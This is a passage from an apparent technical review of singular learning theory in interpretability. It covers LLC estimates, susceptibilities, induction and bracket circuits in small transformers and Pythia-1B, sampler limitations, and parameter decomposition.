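Trained parameters are also not exact minima of the population loss. Developers minimise the loss on a finite training set, and they usually stop before reaching a minimum of even that loss. If the sampler finds parameters with a lower loss than w*, the estimate can become negative, although a true LLC cannot be. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates for deep linear networks were about as accurate at minima found by gradient descent as at exact ones, but this is much weaker evidence that estimates are accurate for a language model in the middle of training.

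One way around the problem is to measure how far the outputs move from those of the trained network, instead of how much the loss rises. The trained network is then at a minimum by definition, because the distance between its outputs and themselves is zero. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) takes this approach and estimates the local volume from a small number of samples, without a localising term. But a volume, unlike the LLC, depends on the choice of parameterisation.

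The theorems are also asymptotic, which means they describe what happens as n goes to infinity and ε goes to zero. In the example of the two solutions, adding a constant of 3 to the complex solution's free energy would move the crossover from about 4,200 examples to about 4,500. Such constants matter less as n grows, but nobody knows how large they are in a language model.

The LLC can also depend on details too fine to matter in practice. If K = 0.0001u² + u⁴, the first term dominates close enough to zero, so the LLC is exactly 1/2. But the second term is larger whenever u is above 0.01, so the volume scales as it would for u⁴ until ε shrinks to around 10⁻⁸. With fewer than about 100 million examples, the posterior behaves as if the LLC were 1/4. An estimate made at a practical temperature would also be near 1/4, which is arguably more useful than the exact value. Urdshals and colleagues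 cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that temperature works like a resolution setting, so they compare LLCs only within a single model and at fixed settings. Much as in Greenspan and colleagues' proposal for features, the result depends on the scale, so researchers need to report the scale they used.

The standard theorems assume independent examples, but the words in a text depend on one another. For pretraining, Urdshals and colleagues treat each full context window as one example, which reasonably describes how some training pipelines feed in data. They acknowledge that their framework does not yet explain abilities a model gains from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

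## How does singular learning theory find structure inside a network?

The LLC is a single number for a whole network, so it doesn't show what any one part does. Researchers have since made the measurement more local, then used it to study how parts of a network respond to changes in the data. Most of them work at Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to neural networks. Much of their evidence comes from one small transformer design with about 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLP blocks.

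### Measuring one head at a time

George Wang and colleagues split the parameters w into v, the parameters of one component, and u, all the others. They hold u at its trained value u* and define the component's LLC as usual, but using only the volume of nearby settings of v. They can also measure the loss on one kind of text, such as code, instead of the whole training distribution.

The LLCs of a network's components don't necessarily add up to the LLC of the whole network. For example, the model y = (a + b)x has an LLC of 1/2. Freezing either parameter leaves the other with an LLC of 1/2, so the parts add up to 1. This happens because freezing the rest of the network hides how other components can compensate for changes in the one being measured.

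Wang and colleagues tracked all 16 heads of the small transformer over 50,000 training steps on the Pile, a large collection of text. They had sorted the heads by behaviour, partly by ablating each one and checking which predictions got worse. Two heads attend to the previous token and one to the current token. Two are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by predicting B after "A B … A". The other 11, which Wang and colleagues call multigram heads, mostly help to predict common short sequences.

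The heads' LLC curves started out alike and then diverged. When a standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups generally matched the types. With only two groups, however, the algorithm put one first-layer multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher final LLCs, while heads that did simple tasks, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower ones. But Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from final LLCs alone.

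Measuring the loss on code gave a better test, because the researchers could predict the results beforehand. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected induction heads to have higher LLCs on code than on ordinary text, and multigram heads to have lower ones. Both predictions were right. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Ablating that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, as expected if it had partly specialised in code.

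### Stages of training

The LLC of the whole network also changes during training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used plateaus in the LLC curve, where the LLC briefly stops rising or falling, to divide training into stages. They then measured what the model had learned in each stage.

| Training steps | Main change |
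|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model gets better at using earlier context |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change found |

The training loss does not show these divisions clearly. Other training runs gave similar stages.

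The LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, where a network moves to solutions with lower loss and higher LLC as the amount of data grows. The free energy formula allows the LLC to fall while the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem. They suggest a plausible cause for a similar fall in a second transformer, trained to infer a linear rule from examples. Many of the weights in its final normalisation step went to zero, so the transformer's output no longer depended on many other parameters.

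It is hard to judge how well the stages fit the changes, because with several boundaries and several measures of behaviour, some would coincide by chance. The last stage matched none of the changes. The heads of the future induction circuit also began to read each other's outputs in the second stage, well before induction appeared in the model's behaviour. A stricter test would choose the measures in advance and compare the LLC's boundaries with randomly placed ones. Even without such a test, the curve can help researchers decide which checkpoints to examine.

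### Susceptibility

An LLC measures how tightly the data constrain a component, but it doesn't identify which data do so. Researchers use susceptibilities to identify them. Elliott and Murfet define susceptibilities for any observable φ, a quantity that depends on the network's parameters.

Let q be the training distribution and q′ a probe distribution, such as code. Mixing in a fraction h of the probe data gives

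q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

If L is the loss on the training distribution and L′ the loss on the probe data, the loss on the mixture is L_h = L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. Write ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of φ over the tempered posterior for the mixture. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes when we start to mix in probe data:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh at h = 0

To calculate it, write the average as a ratio, with π for the prior:

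⟨φ⟩_h = ∫ φ e^(−nβL_h) π dw / ∫ e^(−nβL_h) π dw

Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβΔL. By the quotient rule, the derivative at h = 0 is

−nβ⟨φΔL⟩ + nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ = −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL)

Dividing by nβ gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The right-hand side involves only the original posterior, so a researcher can estimate the response to new data without training on it. To do this, they sample parameters around the trained network and measure how φ and ΔL vary together.

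We can check the formula on a model with one parameter. Let L = w² and L′ = (w − 1)², with a flat prior and φ = w. The posterior for the original data is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), and ΔL = 1 − 2w, so −Cov(w, 1 − 2w) = 2/(2nβ) = 1/(nβ). We can also calculate the result directly. The loss on the mixture is w² − 2hw + h, which is lowest at w = h, so the posterior average of w is h. Its derivative with respect to h is 1, and dividing by nβ gives 1/(nβ), which matches the formula.

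To study a component C, researchers use the observable

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) · [L(w) − L(w*)]

The delta function δ restricts the average to settings where all parameters outside C keep their trained values. The average of φ_C is then proportional to the component's estimated LLC, so the component's susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that LLC changes as the probe data is added to the mixture.

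The probe can also be a single token y in a context x. If ℓ is the negative log-probability that the network gives to y, then the susceptibility is χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L). Averaging these per-token susceptibilities over a probe distribution gives the susceptibility for that distribution.

### A wall inside a lattice

The idea comes from physics, where researchers often learn about the inside of a material by disturbing it slightly and measuring the response. Elliott and Murfet illustrate it with the Ising model, a grid of spins that each equal +1 or −1. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(β Σ sᵢsⱼ), with the sum over neighbouring pairs, so neighbours tend to agree. At high temperature, where β is small, the spins are nearly random. Near β = 0.44, large regions begin to line up.

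They removed a column of spins from a 20 × 20 grid to make a wall, leaving a gap of one site. They then picked one spin in the left half and computed its covariance with the total spin of each half, using 20,000 sampled configurations. By the same argument as above, these covariances measure how much each half would respond to a push on the chosen spin. At β of about 0.35, the covariance with the left half was more than 25 times the covariance with the right half, so someone who had never seen the grid could infer from the covariances that there was a barrier.

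The barrier is visible only at some temperatures. When β was below about 0.2, the spins were almost independent and both covariances were small. Near 0.44, correlations passed through the gap and the ratio fell towards 1. Sampling around a neural network also requires choosing a temperature, and a bad choice could hide real structure.

In a second experiment, a wall separated regions B and C, but both were open to region A. Elliott and Murfet placed two probe spins in each region and computed each probe's covariance with each region. Each probe had a covariance of about 25 to 41 with its own region. Probes in B and C had covariances of 11 to 16 with A, and almost zero with each other's region. These covariances are enough to work out which regions connect. In a neural network, components take the place of the regions and tokens take the place of the probes.

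### Recovering the induction circuit

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a table for the 3-million-parameter transformer. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including code, legal opinions and emails, and estimated the susceptibility of all 16 heads to each token. Then they applied principal component analysis to each layer's table to find the patterns of response that varied most.

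The strongest pattern was nearly the same for every head and mostly separated the ends of words from spaces and the starts of words. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the known induction circuit from the other heads. The circuit's five heads (two induction heads, two previous-token heads and the current-token head) all had positive weights, and the other 11 heads all had negative weights. Among the tokens, this pattern contrasted repeated sequences with the ends of words.

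Such a clean split is unlikely to be luck, since randomly shuffling the signs among the heads in each layer would give the right split in both layers about once in 1,568 attempts. The induction circuit also appeared in this pattern in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starts. However, they already knew which heads to look for. In an unfamiliar model, a researcher would have to decide whether a pattern with 0.4% of the variance was worth interpreting. The next pattern was less clear, with positive weights for five heads, three of which help to match brackets.

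Baker and colleagues interpret the sign of a susceptibility after subtracting each head's average. A negative value means that when a change to the head makes the token less likely, it also tends to raise the overall loss, so the head seems to support that prediction. A positive value suggests that the head opposes it. On this reading, the induction circuit promotes repeated sequences and the other heads suppress them.

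The sign of a token's susceptibility can change with context. For one head, "to" mostly had positive susceptibilities in ordinary English sentences and negative ones in the mathematical typesetting command "\to".

Baker and colleagues say their main limitation is the quality of the sampling. Cost is another limitation, because every component needs its own set of samples. Measuring all 384 heads at one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

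### Clusters of tokens

One can also group tokens that produce similar responses across all the heads. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this for Pythia-14M in *Towards Spectroscopy*, using 780,000 tokens in context from 13 parts of the Pile. They connected each token to the ones with the most similar susceptibilities, then searched for sets with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a set's connections that lead outside it.

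The search found 510 clusters. One contained "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Another contained single letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. The asterisk appeared in different clusters depending on whether it multiplied two numbers or marked text for emphasis. A language model labelled the clusters and people checked the labels. In a random sample of 30, most clusters had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members. The search rejected poorly separated groups, so the clusters don't describe everything the network responds to.

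Gordon and colleagues also have a theory of why clusters form. Suppose we write the true next-token probabilities as a table with one row per context and one column per token. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into a sum of simpler patterns, called modes. For example, if a full stop can precede either a capitalised word or a new line, one mode captures the average mixture and another captures the contrast between the two. Because covariance is linear, the vector of susceptibilities for token y in context x is

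χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄

The number s_αβ(xy) measures how strongly a pair of modes accounts for y following x, and depends only on the text. The vector χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average response zero. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. Tokens from two different patterns can also fall in the same cluster if the model has not learned to distinguish the patterns. Nobody can compute the modes of real text in full, so the claim that each cluster reflects a dominant mode remains a hypothesis.

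Two comparisons suggest that the clusters are not just an artifact of one model. About 51% of them matched a feature in SAEs trained on the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters also stayed together when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their conductance was well below 1, while random sets of tokens scored about 1. But random sets are a weak baseline, because many clusters consist of a single repeated token, and a set of commas might stay together in any model. A better baseline would be random sets of the same token in mixed contexts.

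Clustering the larger models from scratch gave only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances are noisier, or that the models respond to more modes at once. If the problem is sampling, better samplers should recover the missing clusters, but if each token involves many modes, clustering may be the wrong tool.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

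If susceptibilities predict how data change a network, it should be possible to work backwards from a desired change to the data that would cause it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let μ be the list of posterior averages of the observables, and let the matrix χ contain their susceptibilities to a list of possible data changes. Leaving out constant factors, a small change dh in the data produces

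dμ = χ dh

The smallest data change that comes closest to a target dμ is

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which plays the role of an inverse for matrices that may not have one.

Wang and Murfet first tried to strengthen or weaken the induction circuit. Following the equation, they reweighted the training data along the token pattern that Baker and colleagues had paired with the circuit. They multiplied the training loss on tokens that strongly fitted the induction side of the pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With higher weights, they formed sooner, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

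The result confirms that the method had found the relevant tokens. It is partly expected, because removing the reward for continuing repeated sequences should discourage a circuit that continues them. A useful comparison would be to reweight every repeated sequence, which requires no susceptibilities.

The result of their experiment with brackets, described in the last section, is harder to anticipate. The target is to lower the LLC of one solution (checking nesting or only counting brackets) and raise the other's by the same amount. If the two solutions' rows in χ are perpendicular and equally long, the pseudoinverse gives each training string a weight proportional to

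χ(counting) − χ(nesting)

Wang and Murfet looked for strings with a large difference in either direction and found two recognisable kinds. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are badly nested. They added one kind or the other to the data and trained 100 models on each version. They then tested the models on badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, which only the nesting rule rejects.

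Average accuracy on this test was 31% with the original data. Adding almost nested strings reduced it to 0.4%, and all 100 models counted. Adding almost equal strings raised it to 50%. Both shifts were in the predicted direction, but the second happened for a different reason than predicted. Almost equal strings were expected to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered it more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order approximation.

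The result may also have an explanation that does not involve the posterior. An almost nested string breaks the nesting rule only at its end, so it gives a model that checks nesting little evidence of a violation, while an almost equal string breaks the nesting rule for much of its length. Extra examples might favour whichever rule handles them more easily. If so, the susceptibilities would still have helped find the strings, but the result would be weaker evidence for the theory behind the susceptibilities.

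### Structure as shared response

Baker and colleagues define a structure inside a network as a set of components that respond together to a set of data. To find structures, a researcher chooses a list of components and a list of data, and fills a matrix with the susceptibility of each component to each item of data. The researcher does not have to start with a feature or an algorithm. In the induction example, the analysis found the heads and the tokens at the same time, and people named the pattern afterwards.

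This definition has an identifiability problem. In the theory of modes, the response matrix X is a product CP, where C describes how much of each mode each piece of data contains and P describes how each component responds to each mode. As with an SAE's dictionary and codes, many other pairs of matrices have the same product. Principal component analysis selects one pair by requiring the patterns to be perpendicular, but there is no reason why circuits should be. This may be why the induction pattern appeared as a contrast with the ends of words. Baker and colleagues accept that their analysis may recover only combinations of the underlying modes. Clustering doesn't require perpendicular patterns, but it puts each token in at most one cluster, even if the token follows its context for several reasons.

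The researcher also has to choose the components. All the language model experiments above used attention heads. If one head does two jobs, its responses to both go into the same column, and a mechanism spread over parts of several heads may not stand out. The mathematics allows any set of parameters to count as a component, so researchers could use smaller or different units, but it does not determine which units to use.

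People or language models then have to interpret the clusters, and their labels describe the text rather than the computation. Gordon and colleagues found separate clusters for the opening bracket of an HTML tag, the tag's name, and the name inside the matching closing tag. These clusters are good evidence that Pythia-14M responds differently to the parts of a tag, but they do not explain how it keeps track of which tag is open.

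## Does the geometry of the loss agree with circuits found by intervention?

To complete a string of nested brackets, a network must track which brackets are still open. Ji, Wang and Sun used this task in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) to test whether the components that matter most under intervention are also the ones whose parameters the loss constrains most tightly. They studied Pythia-1B at all 154 released training checkpoints. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 components.

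Agreement would help both approaches. Researchers work out circuits one task at a time, whereas a computer can measure the geometry of every component at every checkpoint. But a geometric measurement doesn't show what a component computes. Simon and colleagues list a rigorous foundation for interpretability among the goals of singular learning theorists. George Wang and colleagues hope to match structure in the data, the loss, the training process and the network's computation to one another.

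### How a change of weights acts like a patch

Suppose a researcher changes the weights of one component by u, so that its output changes by Δo. The component affects the rest of the network only through its output, so patching Δo into the original network gives exactly the same predictions as changing the weights. However, a researcher can also patch in values that no change to the component's weights would produce.

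Ji and colleagues measure the effect of u with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. Let K(u) be the average divergence between the trained network's predictions and those of the changed network. The trained network is then an exact minimum of K, as singular learning theory requires.

Now let G(u) list the resulting changes in the network's log-odds on every input. Close to u = 0, K lies between two constant multiples of ‖G‖². Ji and colleagues proved that if the matrix of first derivatives of G has the same rank ρ everywhere near u = 0, then

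λ = ρ/2

where λ is the component's LLC. In the proof, constant rank allows a change of coordinates after which G depends on exactly ρ of them. K then behaves like a sum of ρ squares, so the low-loss volume shrinks like ε^(ρ/2). The LLC is thus half the number of independent constraints that the network's responses place on the component. In y = (a + b)x, for instance, the only constraint is on the sum of a and b, so λ = 1/2.

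The constant-rank condition excludes the cases that make singular learning theory distinctive. For f(x) = uvx, the rank is zero at the centre of the cross and one everywhere else. Freezing part of a model can also create such a case. If K = (y + x²)², the whole model has rank one and an LLC of 1/2, but with y frozen at zero, K becomes x⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. Where the proposition applies, ρ is also the rank of the Fisher information matrix, so that matrix already determines the LLC.

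The proposition also does not imply that a component with a higher LLC has a larger causal effect. Suppose a model's output has mean sθ and variance 1, and training has set θ to 1. Then K = s²(θ − 1)²/2, which gives an LLC of 1/2 for every positive s. Ablating the component by setting θ to zero raises K from 0 to s²/2. This is 0.005 when s = 0.1 and 50 when s = 10, so the effect of ablation differs by a factor of 10,000 even though the LLC is the same.

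### A circuit found without geometry

The strings contained up to four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. Pythia-1B was only moderately good at completing them. On the main test set, it gave the right closing bracket the highest probability 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

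A standard algorithm for this task uses a stack, a list in which each opening bracket goes on top and each closing bracket removes the top entry. To find out how Pythia-1B does the task, Ji and colleagues ablated every component, then restored components one at a time to an ablated network until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. They used probes, attention patterns and patching along single paths to assign roles to 26 components. These fall into five stages: encoding the current token, updating the stack, reading the type of the last open bracket, converting it to a closing bracket, and shaping the final prediction.

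They then checked whether the network uses a stack. They fitted a 24-dimensional subspace to represent which positions in the stack are occupied and by which type of bracket, and removed it from the outputs of five MLP blocks and three heads. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they removed random subspaces of the same dimension instead, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the stack information matters, and the test used no geometric measurements.

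The account is still incomplete. When Ji and colleagues restricted the outputs of 24 components to the subspaces they could name, the network kept 76% of its preference for the right bracket. A search that restores components one at a time might have found a different circuit. But most of the comparisons below cover all 144 components, so they don't depend on which circuit is chosen.

### Adding up curvature or counting directions

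For small changes, K is approximately uᵀFu/2, where F is the component's Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvalues μᵢ are the curvatures of K in different directions. Ji and colleagues measure u in units of the typical size of the weights and draw random changes with standard deviation r. If K is exactly quadratic, the LLC estimate at inverse temperature τ is

q = ½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

When τr² is small, q is proportional to the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the curvatures. When τr² is large, each direction with a curvature well above 1/(τr²) contributes about 1/2, so q is about half the number of these constrained directions. Ji and colleagues call this the large-temperature count, although a large τ means a low temperature.

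A change in curvature can affect the trace much more than the count. If a direction's curvature rises from 0.001 to 0.002, its contribution to the trace doubles, but at τr² = 10⁶ its contribution to the count rises only from 0.4995 to 0.4998.

### Where the two agree

At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by LLC estimate gave a similar order to ranking them by ablation. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLP blocks. This comparison used a fairly small τr², where the LLC estimate and the Fisher trace give almost the same ranking (correlation 0.997).

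Ji and colleagues tested whether geometry and causal effects change at the same times by comparing how each changed between adjacent checkpoints. They first removed whatever the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step could predict. The correlation between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in causal effects was positive for 97% of components, with a median of 0.51.

Most of this agreement comes from a trend that the whole model shares. Pairing each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect of all components, instead of its own effect, gave a correlation of 0.50.

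| Measure | Component's own effect | Median effect of all components | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The Fisher trace can therefore help show when causal effects are changing, but it is less useful for identifying which component is responsible. A component's trace can rise because its input has changed, even if its own weights have not. Ji and colleagues built hybrid networks that took some parameters from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. Changes to a component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change in its Fisher trace, while later parts of the network accounted for 44% and earlier parts for 35%.

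The count is more specific to each component, but it barely tracks which components are in the circuit. Ji and colleagues suggest that when a circuit component becomes more important, its effects grow along directions that the loss already constrains. This happens in the model with output sθ when s increases. The weak match between the count and the circuit is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find circuits this way, because the count is the measure closest to the LLC.

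The gain Fisher predicts ablation effects much better than the Fisher trace does, with a near-perfect correlation. For small g, multiplying a component's output by 1 + g has an effect on predictions equal to g²/2 times the gain Fisher, and setting g = −1 ablates the component completely. The correlation therefore means that the effect of a slight ablation predicts the effect of a full one. This compares two interventions rather than geometry with an intervention. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining correlation with ablation effects.

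### Does the theory add anything to the Fisher information?

The Fisher information describes only the quadratic part of K, so anything singular learning theory adds should appear in the higher-order terms. Ji and colleagues looked for such a contribution among changes that preserve the network's predictions, which they defined mainly as changes with a KL divergence of at most 0.02 and a difference in accuracy of at most two percentage points. At τr² = 10⁴, the leading higher-order correction was typically 0.03% of the LLC estimate. The correction's coefficient also did not identify important components. With the Fisher trace held fixed, its correlation with a component's ablation effect was slightly negative.

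This result follows partly from the choice of region, since any smooth function is approximately quadratic in a small enough region. With larger changes, the LLC estimate for one MLP block rose to 44% above its quadratic part, but changes that large also noticeably altered the network's predictions.

The count, q, also kept growing with τ, although in theory it should level off at the LLC. It roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in τr² up to 10⁶ and was still growing at 10⁸. Pythia-1B's curvatures have no gap between constrained and free directions, so the number of constrained directions depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

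Dmitry Vaintrob had made a similar criticism in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts Watanabe's theorems but argues that a network with many parameters may need an unrealistic amount of data before they describe it well. Exact singularities are also fragile, because almost any small imperfection in the fit makes a minimum regular. One of his examples is a network that learns modular addition. According to a theory that experiments support, its free energy depends mainly on the common distribution from which each neuron's weights are drawn. The leading term is an integral over that distribution and isn't a rational number, so it can't be an LLC, which is always rational.

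Vaintrob still values the experiments on LLC estimates and susceptibilities. He thinks they measure thermodynamic quantities, such as heat capacity, that make sense whether or not a singularity explains them. The Pythia-1B results fit this interpretation well. They suggest that the theory's singular terms have little to do with what researchers currently measure in single components, but they don't disprove the theory, since nobody has reached the limit it describes.

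Higher-order terms look more useful for pairs of components. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a and b are changes in the strengths of two components and

K = log cosh a + log cosh b + log cosh(κab)

The Fisher information is the same for every κ, but removing both components (a = b = −1) raises the loss by log cosh κ (about 1.3 when κ = 2) more than the two separate removals combined. In Pythia-1B, this kind of interaction was measured for 43 pairs of circuit components. With the Fisher information controlled for, the interaction's correlation with the corresponding ablation effect was 0.14 to 0.16 on new sets of strings, against about 0.05 for control pairs. The effect is small but repeatable, and it is not an effect of the LLC, which equals 1 in the example for every κ.

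### When the sampler leaves the neighbourhood

Ji and colleagues had to impose their own limits on the changes because the standard sampler, SGLD, did not stay close to the trained network. After 160 steps of size 0.00001, the sampler's random noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, which is larger than a typical weight in Pythia-1B.

They ran the sampler with its standard settings on five components and the full model at four checkpoints. Weights typically moved by three to seven times their usual size, depending on the step size, and no run ended in the region where predictions are preserved. Most of the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. A much stronger pull towards the trained weights kept the sampler in the region, but it overwhelmed the loss, so the samples reflected little except the pull.

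This casts doubt on earlier estimates for large models. Urdshals and colleagues, who linked the LLC to compression in Pythia models, set the strength of the pull to γ = 300. Given enough steps, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain could then move by about 1/√300 ≈ 0.06. Susceptibilities come from the same kind of sampling, so researchers who report them should also report how far their samples moved and how much the predictions changed.

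Such samples can still contain information. Ji and colleagues trained a probe to read the distance to the last open bracket and measured its accuracy over training. The SGLD estimates correlated with this accuracy at 0.46 after the usual controls, whereas none of the local measures tracked it. The correlation almost vanished for changes between adjacent checkpoints, so the SGLD estimates may reflect only a slow trend shared with the probe's accuracy. At this scale, SGLD measures something closer to a network's tolerance of heavy random damage than to the shape of the loss around the trained parameters.

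### Redundant heads

The eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer can partly replace one another. At step 32,000, ablating all of them together lowered the logit difference between the correct bracket and an incorrect one by 2.80, but the effects of ablating them separately added up to only 0.08. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71 for changes) but not with their joint effect (0.03). Measuring components one at a time misses redundancy, whether by Fisher trace or by ablation.

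Measuring the heads as a group doesn't clearly solve the problem. For a quadratic loss, the joint LLC estimate can't exceed the sum of the separate estimates, and it is lower if the heads share constraints. It was 2.1% lower at step 32,000 and 5.8% lower at the final checkpoint. By then the heads had become much less redundant under ablation, with a joint effect of 1.56 and separate effects adding up to 1.33. The gap between joint and separate measurements therefore grew for the LLC and shrank for ablation, though with so few checkpoints this is only suggestive.

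### Natural text and the choice of coordinates

On brackets in natural text, the correlation between LLC estimates and ablation effects at the final checkpoint was 0.16, down from 0.64 on the artificial strings. Among attention heads it was −0.18. The sample had only 177 closing brackets, so these figures are less certain. The comparison uses each component's geometry and ablation effect on the same text and needs no circuit, so the drop isn't explained by Ji and colleagues' caveat that they had not identified the circuit on natural text. The stack subspace also mattered on natural text, where removing it cut accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%.

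The disagreement appeared even when a component's output was reduced by only 1%, so the size of the ablation doesn't explain it. A more likely reason is that ablation changes the output in one particular direction, whereas the LLC estimate averages over changes to millions of weights.

The result also depends on how one measures distance between parameter settings. Ji and colleagues normally scaled each change to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When they used equal absolute changes for all weights instead, the correlation rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The exact LLC doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but practical estimates do. If a researcher picked the coordinates that agree best with ablation, the geometry would no longer be an independent check on the circuit.

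### Can geometry ground a circuit?

The geometry of the loss can help researchers find circuits. George Wang and colleagues measured the LLCs of the heads in their 3-million-parameter transformer on text generated by a simpler, one-layer model. Midway through training, these LLCs began to fall for a group of first-layer heads. This suggested a new hypothesis, that the heads were shifting from simple word sequences to supporting heads in the second layer. Ablating one second-layer head made the model much worse at predicting closing brackets. Patching along single paths then confirmed the hypothesis by showing that, for nested brackets, this head began to rely on the first-layer group at about the expected time.

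To ground circuits, geometry would also have to determine which components belong to a circuit, or which of two accounts of the circuit is correct. In Pythia-1B, no purely geometric measure could pick out the circuit. A more basic obstacle is that K depends only on the network's ordinary outputs, and two networks can have the same outputs but respond differently to interventions on their internal parts. The proposition allows G to include responses to interventions, which would distinguish such networks. But the researcher would then have to choose the interventions, so the geometry would depend on a choice that is itself disputed.

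Singular learning theorists do not seem to have replied to the study yet. They could fairly object that it covers only one training run and one skill. The model also learned that skill gradually and only in part, while their theory is mainly about abrupt transitions. A better test would use small transformers that learn a skill suddenly, and would keep the samples close to the trained weights. Researchers would predict from the geometry alone which heads form the circuit, and only then ablate them.

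## Can mechanisms be defined in the weights instead of the activations?

The geometric measurements in the last three sections used a network's weights, but mostly for components that the architecture already defines, such as attention heads. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts and treats each part as a candidate mechanism. Goodfire, where much of this work now takes place, compares activations to a model's thoughts and argues that reading them doesn't immediately explain the computation that produced them.

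Activations depend on the data as well as on the computation. Elhage and colleagues' toy network stores five features in two dimensions. If we add a layer that multiplies the two-dimensional vector by the identity matrix, the layer only copies the vector. But the activations lie along five directions because the data have five features, so a dictionary of activations would list five features before the layer, five after it, and the connections between them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to explain why larger dictionaries keep splitting features. The paper suggests first defining mechanisms as steps in the network's algorithm, and then features as the properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms.

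### Directions that don't affect the loss

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), an earlier proposal, also started from the weights. It argued that free directions, in which the weights can move without changing the loss, hide a network's structure. In y = (a + b)x, for instance, y depends only on a + b, so we could change coordinates to a + b and a − b and ignore the second. Researchers already have workarounds for the free directions that come from the architecture, such as those inside attention heads. Singular learning theory suggested that trained networks have additional free directions, so the paper proposed finding coordinates that remove those too, and looking for separate modules in the new coordinates.

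Ji and colleagues' results on Pythia-1B make this look difficult, because they found no gap between constrained and free directions, and so no obvious place to stop discarding. But other work uses a different form of the idea, in which a direction can matter on some inputs and be free on others. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue should matter only when the model uses that fact. Braun and colleagues, who name research on degeneracy as a direct inspiration, look for directions that are free on most inputs. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) take a related approach, looking for simple weight directions, only a few of which are needed to rebuild the gradient on any one input.

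### Parts that sum to the network

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights. A decomposition is a set of lists of the same length that sum to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

On each input x, a few parts should be enough to reproduce the output. If s_c(x) is 1 for those parts and 0 for the rest, then

f(x | Σ s_c(x) P_c) ≈ f(x | θ)

These two conditions are too weak. Suppose a network computes y = 3x with a single weight of 3. We could split the weight into 3, 3 and −3, use the first part on positive inputs and the second on negative inputs, and never use the third. The parts sum to 3, and each input needs only one part to get the exact answer, but the network does not treat positive and negative inputs differently.

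Braun and colleagues therefore also require that the unused parts be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination. On a positive input, leaving in the second part gives 6x and leaving in the third gives 0, so this decomposition fails. The same requirement excludes a decomposition with one part for every training example, which would be a lookup table.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

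Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), has three aims:

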